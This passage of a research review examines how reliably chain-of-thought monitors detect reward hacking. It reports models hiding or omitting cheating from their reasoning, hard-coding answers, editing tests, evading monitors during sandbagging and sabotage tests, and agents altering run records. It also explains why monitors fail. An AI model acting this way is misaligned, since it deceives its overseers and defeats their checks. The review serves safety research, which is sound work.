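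Combining reward targeting with mind & face removed the spillover in the terminal task without lowering the reward much. In the hint task, each remedy preserved the mentions of the hint but made the model worse at the task, and with both, its reward was close to zero. A developer would need to find out why the remedies failed in the hint task before using them on a commercial model.

A third experiment is weaker evidence of hiding. Qwen-14B had to factor the derivative of a polynomial, and it lost reward if its output contained the derivative in fully expanded form. The expanded form also vanished from its reasoning, and the two remedies together brought most of it back. But a reader of the researchers' post pointed out that the model had stopped writing out the expanded derivative, which was the penalised behaviour, so it had nothing left to hide. One author agreed that this was not obfuscation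 and said they had clarified the point in a revision of the paper. The experiment shows that a penalty on the output can change the method a model uses in its reasoning.

Even the two clearer experiments involve shortcuts that take little reasoning. Rohin Shah made this objection to the team's earlier research note, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* (2025), and added that with a single task the model could learn tricks specific to it. The later paper uses more than one task, but copying an answer from a script or a hint is still easy. Drori and colleagues accept this limit and say their results are consistent with earlier findings that models don't hide reasoning they need to write down. The chains of thought lost reasoning that the model could do without, and some also described one method when the model had clearly used another.

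The penalty in these experiments also applied to mentioning the shortcut, not to using it. The model couldn't earn the task reward without the shortcut, so it had no honest alternative. If an output monitor recognised the cheating itself, a model able to solve the task properly might do so. The experiments are closest to training in which a grader marks down answers where the model admits something unwelcome, such as having guessed. Drori and colleagues recommend that developers of frontier models check whether their existing safety training has this effect, but they haven't shown that it does.

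### The KL penalty

*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026), by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports training runs in which models' reasoning did not match their behaviour. Spillover starts with a penalty on something in the output, but these runs had no such penalty. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty, a common part of reinforcement learning, caused the mismatch.

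KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers use the penalty to stop a model from drifting too far from the version that training started with. If *p* gives the probabilities of the model in training and *p*₀ those of the starting model, the algorithm maximises

reward − β × average of log [*p*(*y*) / *p*₀(*y*)],

where the average runs over the texts *y* that the model in training writes. A text that the model now writes ten times as often as it used to contributes log 10, or about 2.3. The number β sets how strong the penalty is, and setting it to 0 turns the penalty off. Since the text *y* includes the chain of thought, a KL penalty puts some pressure on the reasoning even when nobody grades what it says.

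Golechha and colleagues were trying to reproduce an Anthropic study of whether models that learn reward hacking go on to misbehave in other ways. They trained open models on programming contest problems and left three flaws in the scoring. For example, a program could quit with a success code before any test ran, or redefine equality so that every comparison came out true. In the runs relevant to the KL penalty, the prompt described the hacks, prohibited them and required the model's reasoning to be faithful to its output. The reward depended on passing the tests and putting the reasoning between the right tags, not on what the reasoning said.

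The researchers compared two training runs of Olmo-7B that differed only in the KL penalty. Both learned to hack at similar rates. Without the penalty (β = 0), the model tended to reason about the hack. With β = 0.02, it was much more likely to work on a genuine algorithm in its chain of thought and then submit the hack. The larger Olmo-32B showed the same pattern.

A KL penalty could favour silent hacks over hacks planned openly in the chain of thought, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Suppose the starting model plans a hack in one chain of thought in 1,000 and carries out half of those plans, while after ordinary reasoning it hacks one time in 100. Open hacks then make up 1 in 2,000 of its attempts, and silent hacks about 1 in 100. A trained model that always hacks openly, but otherwise writes as the starting model would, has a divergence of log 2,000, or 7.6. One that always hacks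 silently has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6. With β at 0.02, the silent model's penalty is 0.06 points smaller. The difference is small, but both models pass every test, so their rewards are otherwise equal.

The same arithmetic can favour open hacking. If the starting model hacked after ordinary reasoning only one time in 10,000, a silent hacker would have a divergence of 9.2, more than an open hacker's. On this account, a KL penalty preserves whichever kind of hacking was more likely in the starting model. That fits a suggestion by Golechha and colleagues that their silent models had mostly memorised the hacks, since a model can produce a memorised hack without planning.

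They avoid claiming that the KL penalty causes unfaithful reasoning, because they made only two comparisons and didn't repeat them with different random seeds. A later post on the question, from June 2026, still calls the work a preliminary investigation in its title. The penalty is also unlikely to be the only cause. In another set of runs, apparently without the penalty (β = 0), Olmo-32B was first trained on documents about the hacks and also hacked without mentioning them.

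Turning the penalty off would not clearly be an improvement either. Golechha and colleagues saw more misbehaviour on unrelated tests in the runs without it, where the model reasoned openly about hacking. Some of that difference might not be real, since they point out that misbehaviour is harder to detect in a model whose reasoning is unfaithful.

### Leaving things out without any training to hide

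In all these cases, training made the reasoning less informative. But the reasoning may have been incomplete to begin with. Such omissions are a separate problem from learned hiding, because a developer can't fix them by removing a penalty.

The best-known measurements come from Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (April 2025). The researchers took two models that nobody had trained to conceal hints and gave them test questions along with hints about the answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, the chain of thought mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek R1, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame, in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026).

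In a further experiment, Anthropic rewarded the models for choosing wrong answers that the hints suggested. The models often made up a justification for the wrong answer and did not mention the hint. For judging intent, an invented justification is worse than an omission alone, because it looks like evidence of an honest mistake.

The 25% figure has since drawn criticism. Exame reports that Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava, in a paper at the 2026 ACL conference on computational linguistics, showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For instance, a model might lean towards the hinted answer from the first line and then write out steps that do lead to it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that didn't mention the hint passed other measures of faithfulness. This is a good reason not to call every explanation that omits the hint false. It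 doesn't help much with trace labels, because a reader looking for signs of the shortcut still won't find them in the text.

The hint experiments also measure something broader than intent. A hint can sway a model that doesn't intend to exploit it, just as the patient's sex swayed the medical diagnoses that Bürger and colleagues studied. So the 2025 figures don't estimate how often a model that intends to cheat admits it in its reasoning.

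More direct evidence comes from a study of cheating that AISI published in July 2026. AISI gave five models from OpenAI and Anthropic a set of hacking exercises, each with clear rules and an intended route to the solution, and ran each model 475 times. It did not prompt them to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The models searched for solutions online, attacked systems outside the exercise and probed the evaluation software for answers.

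AISI found that the models often did not reason about the cheating in their chain of thought. Some wrote almost nothing before they cheated. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) explains that this happens because the model determines how much it writes before each action. Others considered whether the action was cheating and went ahead anyway. When AISI asked the models afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong in fewer than half of the cases. AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

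These episodes resemble reward hacking much more closely than using a hint in a quiz does, and they show that current models leave cheating out of their reasoning without being told to. The reason for the omission is unclear. A model may write nothing about a web search because the search needs no thought, or because earlier training discouraged it from discussing such things. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the language model it used as a monitor may have missed some cases. Silent cheating is probably more common among the missed cases than among the detected ones, since cheating is easier to spot when a model announces it.

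Models can leave information out of their reasoning even when nothing penalizes them for including it, so a developer might have to reward openness to reduce these omissions. Anwar and colleagues also applied their reward for informative reasoning to models whose reasoning had not been degraded, and monitors that read the chain of thought became better at predicting unsafe responses.

### What current models can keep out of their reasoning

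A model that leaves something out of its reasoning by habit may be unable to do so on purpose. In March 2026, this seemed true of the leading models, which all did badly on CoT-Control, OpenAI's test of whether models can follow instructions about their reasoning. OpenAI also ran an automatic search for prompts to raise the scores. It found some that worked for the instructions used in the search, but they helped little with new kinds of instruction, such as writing without spaces between words.

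OpenAI called CoT-Control a practical proxy. Avoiding a keyword or writing in lower case is quite different from concealing a plan, and models control some features of their reasoning better than others. The ideal test would check whether a model that had developed a harmful goal by itself could keep that goal out of its reasoning. OpenAI presented CoT-Control as an early warning and said it would start reporting the scores in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models.

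In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on evaluations without being caught. It could also sometimes carry out certain kinds of sabotage, at OpenAI's request, without being caught by the company's internal monitors. OpenAI saw no evidence of steganography, in which a model hides a message inside text that appears to be about something else.

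A newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, is even better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests, according to its system card, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Mowshowitz doubts that this kind of monitoring will remain useful where it matters most. He accepts that, for now, a monitor that sees both the reasoning and the actions could catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

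OpenAI looked for the causes of this trend in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on 10 November 2026. It tracked CoT controllability, which CoT-Control measures, and how well models can solve problems without writing any reasoning. OpenAI found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model (the model before any reinforcement learning) has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text more accurately. Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' text can increase controllability.

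The result on reinforcement learning conflicts with CoT-Control, in which more reinforcement learning went with less control over reasoning. But OpenAI's most striking evidence in March came from one small open model trained on mathematics. The effect probably depends on what the training rewards, so a developer can't assume more reinforcement learning will keep a model's reasoning hard to control.

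OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent, although it calls both abilities imperfect proxies. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. Инк also describes a commercial pressure toward models that are harder to monitor. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor, but it uses more computing power. A company that serves millions of requests therefore has a reason to choose the larger model.

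AISI has been measuring similar abilities in frontier models before their release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing down any working, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The hardest problems that earlier models could solve this way would take the student an estimated 6 minutes.

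Korbak and colleagues argue that models need the chain of thought as working memory. This still holds in principle, but the amount a model can do without writing out its reasoning has grown quickly. Most of the reward hacks described so far would take a programmer well under 40 minutes to think of. The comparison is loose, since a model may be much better at algebra than at planning when it reasons silently, but it suggests that fewer kinds of misbehaviour now require a chain of thought.

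AISI also told models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. CoT-Control likewise found that control weakens as reasoning gets longer. A reader is therefore more likely to see content the model was supposed to omit in a long episode.

### Following an instruction to hide and hiding unprompted

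These tests show what models can do when asked, but they don't show that a model will hide anything unprompted. CoT-Control and AISI's omission test both measure how well a model follows an instruction, and 凤凰网 notes that AISI gives no figures on how common the behaviour is in actual use. OpenAI's results on sandbagging and sabotage also come from settings where it pushed Astra to evade the monitors. To hide an aim unprompted, a model would need the ability these tests measure, an aim to hide, and some tendency to hide it.

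The finding that Astra includes less incriminating information in its reasoning comes closer to showing unprompted hiding, but it has an innocent explanation. A model that can do more without writing out its reasoning will write less about everything, including its misbehaviour.

The evidence about Astra's conduct outside such tests is mixed. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's agents have tried to alter the records of their own runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. Their reasoning stayed transparent in those cases, and METR found no evidence that any agent had tampered with its reasoning. That is reassuring, although investigators are more likely to discover an incident if the agent wrote down its plan. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once it told them that a monitor was watching. Shorter reasoning leaves less text from which to judge what an agent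 was trying to do, even if the agent isn't hiding a plan.

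## What goes wrong when intent labels are taken from the chain of thought?

A monitor trained on intent labels taken from the chain of thought learns to recognise episodes in which the model writes that it intends to cheat. It can miss episodes in which the model intends to cheat but doesn't write it down. These are rare while models write down nearly everything they intend. Once a model has learned to leave its plans out, the monitor can miss most of the cheating and still score perfectly on a test set labelled the same way.

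### The argument step by step

Training adjusts a monitor so that its score for each episode moves closer to the episode's label, whether or not the label reflects what the model was aiming at. If sentences such as "I'll just return the expected values" appear in every episode labeled "cheating" and in no others, a monitor can fit the labels perfectly by looking only for such sentences, and training won't push it to look for anything else.

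An intent label taken from the chain of thought records the aim the model stated. If the text mentions no plan to cheat, the episode gets the label "honest", although the reader knows only that the model didn't mention one.

Training can make a model's stated aim differ from its actual aim, as it did with OpenAI's coding agents. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) derives conditions for this from a simple mathematical model of reinforcement learning. A penalty on detected cheating can restore honest work on tasks the AI system is confident it can solve. On other tasks, the penalty replaces open cheating with concealed cheating whenever concealment reduces the reward by less than the penalty it avoids and concealed cheating earns more reward than honest work. Both conditions held in the earlier example with a penalty of 0.8 points. If a task is unsolvable and cheating and hiding each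 reduce the reward only slightly, Hochberg finds that only near-certain detection deters hiding.

A monitor trained on labels from the chain of thought therefore learns to detect statements of intent. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reach this conclusion about deception detectors, which need the same kind of label. If the labels come only from the chain of thought, all unstated deception is labelled benign, and nobody can tell whether a detector is picking up deception or only talk about it. A detector trained on stated deception might also recognise unstated deception, but testing this would require correctly labelled examples of unstated deception, which the chain of thought can't supply.

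One objection to this argument is that a model whose chain of thought mentions no intention may not have one. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that another team trained to summarise loan applications. The training data rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been planning to get around the monitor or have picked up a habit of writing more harshly about some nationalities. Smith and colleagues would guess that it was a habit, because the task was so narrow, but say that telling the two apart takes further investigation. If it was a habit, a label of "no intent" would be correct, but only by luck, because a label taken from the chain of thought would be the same if the model had kept a plan to itself.

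### An invented example

A hypothetical example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 episodes, and the model intends to cheat in 200 of them. A reader labels each episode from its chain of thought, recognises every stated plan to cheat, and mislabels 1% of the 800 honest episodes as cheating. In the first case, the model states its aim in 95% of the cheating episodes. In the second, training has taught the model to hide its aim, so it states it in only 10% of them.

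| | 95% state the aim | 10% state the aim |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating, labelled cheating | 190 | 20 |
| Honest, labelled cheating | 8 | 8 |
| Cheating, labelled honest | 10 | 180 |
| Honest, labelled honest | 792 | 792 |
| Share of "cheating" labels that are right | 96% | 71% |
| Share of "honest" episodes that are cheating | 1.2% | 18.5% |

When an open model's episode is labelled "honest", the chance that the model cheated in it falls from 20% to 1.2%. For a secretive model, the chance falls only to 18.5%, so the developer learns little from the label. The number of episodes labelled as cheating also falls, from 198 with the open model to 28 with the secretive one. The developer could mistakenly conclude that training had removed most of the cheating, although the true number is still 200.

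Suppose the developer trains a monitor on the secretive model's episodes, and the monitor reproduces the trace labels perfectly. Its recall against those labels is 100% and its AUC is 1, because it flags all 28 episodes labeled as cheating and no others. But it catches only 20 of the 200 episodes in which the model actually cheated, so its true recall is 10%. Its true AUC is about 0.55, counting tied scores as half, barely better than guessing.

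A held-out test set, the usual protection against a monitor that has learned the wrong thing, doesn't help here because its labels contain the same mistake as the training labels.

The test can even favour the worse monitor. Suppose a second monitor checks the agent's edits and catches the 20 open cheats and 140 of the 180 silent ones, and flags no honest episodes. The trace labels count those 140 catches as false alarms and the 8 honest episodes mislabelled as cheating as misses, so the second monitor gets a recall of 71% and a false positive rate of 14%. A developer comparing the two monitors on these scores would keep the first, which catches 10% of the cheating, and discard the second, which catches 80%.

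### Why random errors would do less harm

Developers often train useful classifiers on imperfect labels, but these errors are especially damaging because of which episodes they affect. Suppose the developer had correct labels for all 1,000 episodes, but a software bug changed a random 90% of the "cheating" labels to "honest" and a random 1% of the "honest" labels to "cheating". The counts would be the same as in the right-hand column of the table, but the 20 cheating episodes still labeled correctly would be a random sample of all 200, including silent ones. A monitor trained on them could learn what cheating looks like in general.

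Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, proved that a learning algorithm can correct for errors of this kind, where the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Let *a* be the share of cheating episodes with the label "honest", and *b* the share of honest episodes with the label "cheating". For an episode with certain features, let *p* be the probability that it really is cheating and *q* the probability that its label says so. Then

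*q* = (1 − *a*) *p* + *b* (1 − *p*), and therefore *p* = (*q* − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*).

With *a* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.01, an episode that is certainly cheating has a 10% chance of the label "cheating", and one that is certainly honest has a 1% chance. Ranking episodes by *q* therefore still puts them in the right order, though the values span a narrow range. The monitor should raise the alarm when *q* passes 0.055, its value when *p* is 0.5, rather than when *q* passes 0.5. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), a paper on a classification problem in astronomy, points out that the threshold is the only difficulty. With enough data, the best classifier learned from such labels has the same curve of recall against false positive rate as one learned from correct labels, and so the same AUC.

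Natarajan and colleagues also changed the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, so that on average the noisy labels give the same loss as the true ones. On an artificial dataset, they corrupted 40% of the training labels, and their methods still classified over 88% of cases correctly. The correction divides by 1 − *a* − *b*, so the algorithm needs far more episodes when that divisor is as small as 0.09. The developer also has to know the error rates or be able to tune for them. According to *Peer Loss Functions* (2019), most earlier methods either assumed that the rates were known or estimated them using correct labels, several noisy labels per case or extra assumptions.

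Trace labels break the assumption behind all this, because their errors depend on the same text the monitor reads. Among episodes without a stated plan, every cheating episode gets the wrong label and every honest one gets the right label, so *a* is 1, *b* is 0, and *q* is 0 whatever *p* is. The divisor 1 − *a* − *b* is also 0, so the formula for *p* gives 0/0. The averages of 0.9 and 0.01 over the whole dataset don't show this.

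*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) studies labeling errors whose probability varies from case to case. Some of these errors are harmless too. If a blurry photograph is equally likely to be mislabeled whichever class it belongs to, and that chance is below a half, the best classifier stays the same. The ranking of cases can also survive if the errors are concentrated on borderline cases. But Menon and colleagues assume throughout that the two error rates add up to less than 1 for every case. They note that when the sum is exactly 1, the label is independent of the truth. The same is true of a label taken from the chain of thought when the episode has no stated plan.

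Collecting more episodes doesn't solve the problem. Im and Grigas (2023) proved in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* that when labeling errors can depend on both the case and its true class, no method can guarantee an error below a constant proportional to the average rate of wrong labels, however large the sample. They conclude that a learner needs either some correct labels or strong assumptions about the data. A second reader of the same chains of thought wouldn't supply correct labels, because both readers would miss the episodes where the chain of thought doesn't reveal the intent.

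A developer could try to make the label errors more random by training a monitor that sees only the agent's actions. If open and silent cheats involved the same kinds of actions, the errors in the trace labels would be unrelated to what this monitor sees, and it could learn from the open cheats to catch the silent ones. This probably works in part. But silent cheats are likely to be the ones that take little thought, so a monitor trained on elaborate open cheats might still miss an agent quickly copying three answers. The developer would need independent labels to measure how much the monitor missed.

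### What an admission and a silence are worth

Trace labels combine two kinds of evidence that should be treated differently. A likelihood ratio measures the strength of a piece of evidence. It is the rate at which the evidence appears in cheating episodes divided by the rate at which it appears in honest ones. Multiplying the initial odds of cheating by this ratio gives the odds after seeing the evidence. In the invented example, the initial odds are 200 to 800, or 1 to 4.

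| Evidence | Ratio if 95% state the aim | Ratio if 10% state the aim |
|---|---|---|
| The reader sees an admission | 0.95 / 0.01 = 95 | 0.10 / 0.01 = 10 |
| The reader sees none | 0.05 / 0.99 ≈ 0.05 | 0.90 / 0.99 ≈ 0.91 |

When the model hides its aim, an apparent admission in the chain of thought still multiplies the odds that it had that aim by 10, which brings them to 2.5 to 1, or 71%. But the absence of an admission divides the odds by only 1.1, compared with about 20 when the model doesn't hide its aim.

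The factor by which an admission multiplies the odds of cheating also fell, from 95 to 10, but more careful reading could restore it. If the share of honest episodes that are misread fell from 1% to 0.1%, the factor would rise to 100. More careful reading would leave the ratio for silence at 0.90, because the missing information isn't in the text. A developer can therefore keep admissions as evidence of cheating but should treat silent episodes as unlabelled, not as honest. Methods exist for learning from positive and unlabelled examples, and Natarajan and colleagues note that their framework covers this case, but it would require the open cheats to be a random sample of all the cheats.

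Giving too much weight to the absence of cheating in a chain of thought can also cancel out other evidence. Suppose an agent's edit looks suspicious enough to make cheating and honesty equally likely. A reader who then finds an innocent chain of thought, and still believes the model is open, lowers the chance of cheating from 50% to about 5%. If the model is secretive, the chance should fall only to 48%.

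Something like this may have happened in a security simulation run by AISI. According to Exame, GPT-6.2 Astra acted as the monitor and missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation. When it also received the full chain of thought, it missed 51%. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of records nor an explanation. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots, and OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. This is a single unexplained comparison, and in other experiments the reasoning helped. But it suggests that plausible reasoning can lead a reader to drop a correct suspicion.

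### Admissions that are not admissions

The value of an admission depends on how rarely honest episodes look like cheating, and an estimate of 1% may be too low. A model working on the date function might write that the expected answers are in the test file and it could return those, but the user needs a function that works for any date, so it will write one. A reader or a keyword search looking for plans to use the test file could easily label this episode as cheating, even though the model rejects the shortcut. Checking what the agent did next usually shows whether it cheated, but the chain of thought alone may not, since some of the models in AISI's study of cheating considered whether an action was cheating and then went ahead.

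If the reader misread 5% of honest episodes in this way, the secretive model's 1,000 episodes would include 40 false admissions and 20 real ones. An admission would only double the odds of cheating, and two thirds of the "cheating" labels would be wrong. A monitor trained on these labels would mostly learn to flag a model for thinking openly about a shortcut and rejecting it. If the developer also used that monitor as a penalty, training would discourage this openness.

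Fiction causes similar mistakes. Smith and colleagues describe a benchmark prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent guarding documents under the White House, with the President asking about a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered in character, included stage directions about keeping its face calm, and assured him that everything was secure. The text describes someone concealing the truth, but the model may have treated the prompt as a writing exercise and not been trying to deceive anyone. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini to guess who writes prompts like these, it often named an AI safety researcher.

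### METR's case for reading the reasoning

The argument so far assumes that a reader looks for a stated aim. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can reveal what a model is doing even when it contains no admission, or a false one. In one example, a model is given a clue that the answer is 7 + 8 × 2. The model claims to have seen in a dream that it should multiply 8 by 2, then adds 7 and answers 23. Its account of where the numbers came from is false, but a reader can still see every step of the calculation.

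METR began with Anthropic's hint tests, which used multiple-choice questions that a model could get right by luck, without using the hint. When METR gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 such questions twice without hints, the model got 52 wrong the first time and 16 of those right the second time. METR therefore switched to hard maths problems with whole-number answers and kept only those that the model had failed in all ten attempts. If the model solved one of these after seeing a hint, it had almost certainly used the hint. For comparison, METR collected solutions to problems that the model could sometimes solve, with no hint in the prompt. METR could then tell which episodes involved a hint without reading any chain of thought.

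The 131 clues ranged from a plain statement of the answer to puzzles hidden in emails or code. METR measured how well each model could decode a clue without writing any reasoning. In 21,272 episodes, the model needed its chain of thought to use the clue. METR found only three of these in which the model plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue, and the ground truth for those three may have been wrong.

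METR then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had used a clue. It caught 99.3% of the episodes with a clue and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. In the invented example, a reader this accurate would catch about 199 of the 200 cheating episodes and wrongly accuse about 30 honest ones. Fewer than two of the 771 episodes it cleared would involve cheating, so a clean verdict would be strong evidence that an episode was honest.

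Surprisingly, o3 also caught about 99% of the cases in which the clue was simple enough for the model to use without reasoning. The difficulty of the maths problems probably explains much of this. An honest solution would need a long derivation, so an answer without one is suspicious, whatever the model writes about its source. Checking whether the reasoning accounts for the answer therefore gives a reader more evidence than looking only for an admission.

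METR's detector was also hard to evade with prompts. Specialists spent 119 hours writing instructions meant to make the models hide their use of clues, including one to think like a caveman who gets his numbers from trees and stars. The models became less truthful about easy clues, but their chains of thought looked so strange that o3 still detected the clue use.

METR lists several reasons for caution. By default, the models usually ignored the clues (Claude Sonnet 3.7 ignored many of them more than 85% of the time), so METR had to write an unnatural prompt telling them to use the clues. Episodes with and without clues therefore had different prompts, and oddities in the reasoning probably made detection easier. METR also relied only on prompting and didn't train any model to evade the detector. Training could teach a model to write a convincing derivation and then submit the clue's answer,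 which is close to what Olmo-7B did in one of Golechha and colleagues' runs.

METR expects the chain of thought to be least useful for simple behaviour, such as letting a protected characteristic influence the assessment of a job application. The loan model is an example. Smith and colleagues similarly considered trace labels sound for the models of late 2025, because the most sophisticated deception they knew of still relied on written reasoning. They added that researchers might be unable to measure deception that models never put into words. This is compatible with AISI's later finding that models often cheat without reasoning about it, since searching for a solution online takes much less planning than a sustained deception. Trace labels can therefore be accurate for a model's elaborate schemes but poor for its quick shortcuts. METR could measure its detector's accuracy only because it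 had designed the experiment so that the true labels did not come from the chain of thought.

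## What can a check of the outcome say about intent?

An outcome check looks at what a model did or produced, for example by running tests the model never saw or by comparing files before and after the episode. A label based on such a check doesn't depend on the chain of thought, so a model can't invalidate it by leaving its plan unwritten. But the check records an act or a result, and it reveals intent only if an honest attempt could not have left the same evidence.

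### Hidden tests

*EvilGenie* compared hidden tests with the verdicts of language-model judges and human reviewers to see how well the tests identify reward hacking. It used 154 hard programming-contest problems. For each one, the agent got a folder with the problem, a solution template, the visible tests and the script that ran them, and it could edit every file.

Three commercial coding agents took part: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between them they submitted 14 programs that passed all the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. Seven were reward hacks, three used a rough heuristic that worked for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. Labeling programs by hidden tests alone would have wrongly marked at least the four honest attempts as reward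 hacks.

Each of the honest programs failed only one hidden test, so a developer could avoid some false accusations by requiring several failures. But this rule could miss programs that combine a general algorithm with some hard-coded answers, which agents often write and which pass many of the hidden tests. *EvilGenie* therefore treated even a single failure as suspicious and left the decision to a human reviewer.

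Some bad programs also pass the hidden tests. A heuristic program might solve small inputs by brute force and return 0 for all large ones. In three episodes, Claude wrote a heuristic program that passed both the visible and hidden tests because the problem's test cases were poorly spread. Test results also can't distinguish a failed cheat from an honest failure. On three of the 145 problems with sound tests, Claude hard-coded answers for only a few of the test cases, and two of the three programs failed even the visible tests.

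The judges did better. GPT-5 read each problem and the final program. On the problems with sound tests, it made one false accusation and caught all the known hacks. But there were few known hacks, and the human reviewers examined only 27 submissions, nearly all already flagged by an automatic method. They only spot-checked the rest, so a cheat that every method missed would normally count as honest.

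### Comparing files

The simplest file comparison checks whether the agent changed the tests. A difference leaves almost no doubt that it did, but can reveal little about its intent. On five problems, Gemini deleted the test script after its program had passed, and the program was correct each time. *EvilGenie* attributes the deletions to training that taught the model to clean up its own test files.

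In another episode, Gemini edited the script after a failed run. In its chain of thought, it attributed the failure to the way the script handled input and output, but its edit also removed the time limit. Gemini's final program was correct by the original script, so the edit gave it no advantage. *EvilGenie* counts the episode as reward hacking because the edit removed the time limit, though a well-meant repair that changed too much would have left the same files.

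### Tests that no honest program can pass

The agents cheated much more on the nine problems whose tests rejected some correct answers. Codex hard-coded answers on four of them, Claude on three and Gemini on two. If no honest solution can pass a test, passing it is itself evidence of cheating.

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) builds tasks of this kind from existing benchmarks, using 103 contest problems from LiveCodeBench and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench. A language model altered the tests in two ways. For the date function, the "one-off" version would change one expected answer, so that the correct result for 1 March 2024 to 1 March 2025 is listed as 366 days instead of 365. The "conflicting" version would keep the original test and add another that lists 366 for the same dates.

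An agent could honestly take the 366 to mean that the user counts both end dates, but a program written on that assumption would fail the unaltered tests. To pass the conflicting version, a function would have to return two different answers for the same input. Some agents passed by editing the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others counted the calls to the function and changed the answer on the second call, or returned an object programmed to compare as equal to anything.

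An altered test is useful only if it is impossible to pass honestly. So Zhong and colleagues ran each altered SWE-bench test on the original correct fix and on an empty one, and dropped the task if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off tasks and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They skipped the check for LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions for it.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Each pass shows that the agent's work violated the specification, but not what the agent thought the user wanted. Results with different prompts give some indication of that. One prompt for the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks asked for a function that met the specification and told the agent not to modify the tests. With this prompt, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated more than 85% of the time. A stricter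 prompt told the agent to stop and report any flawed test instead of writing code to pass it. GPT-5's rate fell to 1%, but o3's fell only to 33%.

Most of GPT-5's cheating under the looser prompt could therefore reflect a belief that the user wanted the tests to pass, however odd they were. o3's remaining 33% is harder to explain that way. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, agents had to keep working for a fixed number of turns. When Zhong and colleagues let them hand a flawed task to a human, the cheating rate dropped from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but much less for Claude Opus 4.1.

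*EvilGenie* objects that many of the hacks in these experiments correct a wrong test, which a user might welcome despite the instruction. A pass isn't quite proof of a violation either. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, almost no program passed, but in most cases where one did, the agent seems to have written a program general enough to handle unexpected tests.

Even so, these labels can expose a weak monitor, because they don't depend on anyone's reading of the transcript. Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, used as monitors, caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench. In one missed episode, the agent was asked to stop a database tool from relying on outdated option names. The altered test passed only if the outdated name took precedence when both were present. The agent wrote code that did this and called it backward compatibility, and the monitor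 accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agent invented the excuse or misunderstood the task.

A label that records only that a solution passed its tests can also cover behaviour with different consequences. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 LiveCodeBench problems with incorrect tests until it learned to hack. In some runs, the prompt said that reward hacking was acceptable in this case. Those models scored about as well on tests of wider misbehaviour, such as blackmail and framing a colleague, as models that had never learned to hack. Models that learned to hack without permission scored clearly worse. Golechha and colleagues found no benefit from permission in their experiments, so the effect may depend on the model or the setting.

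### Attempts and successes

Hidden tests and impossible tasks both miss failed attempts to cheat. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how this omission affects a monitor. They had Qwen3-8B work on contest problems for up to three rounds, with test feedback after each. The agent could edit the tests in only one of the two versions. The dataset contains 173,561 episodes.

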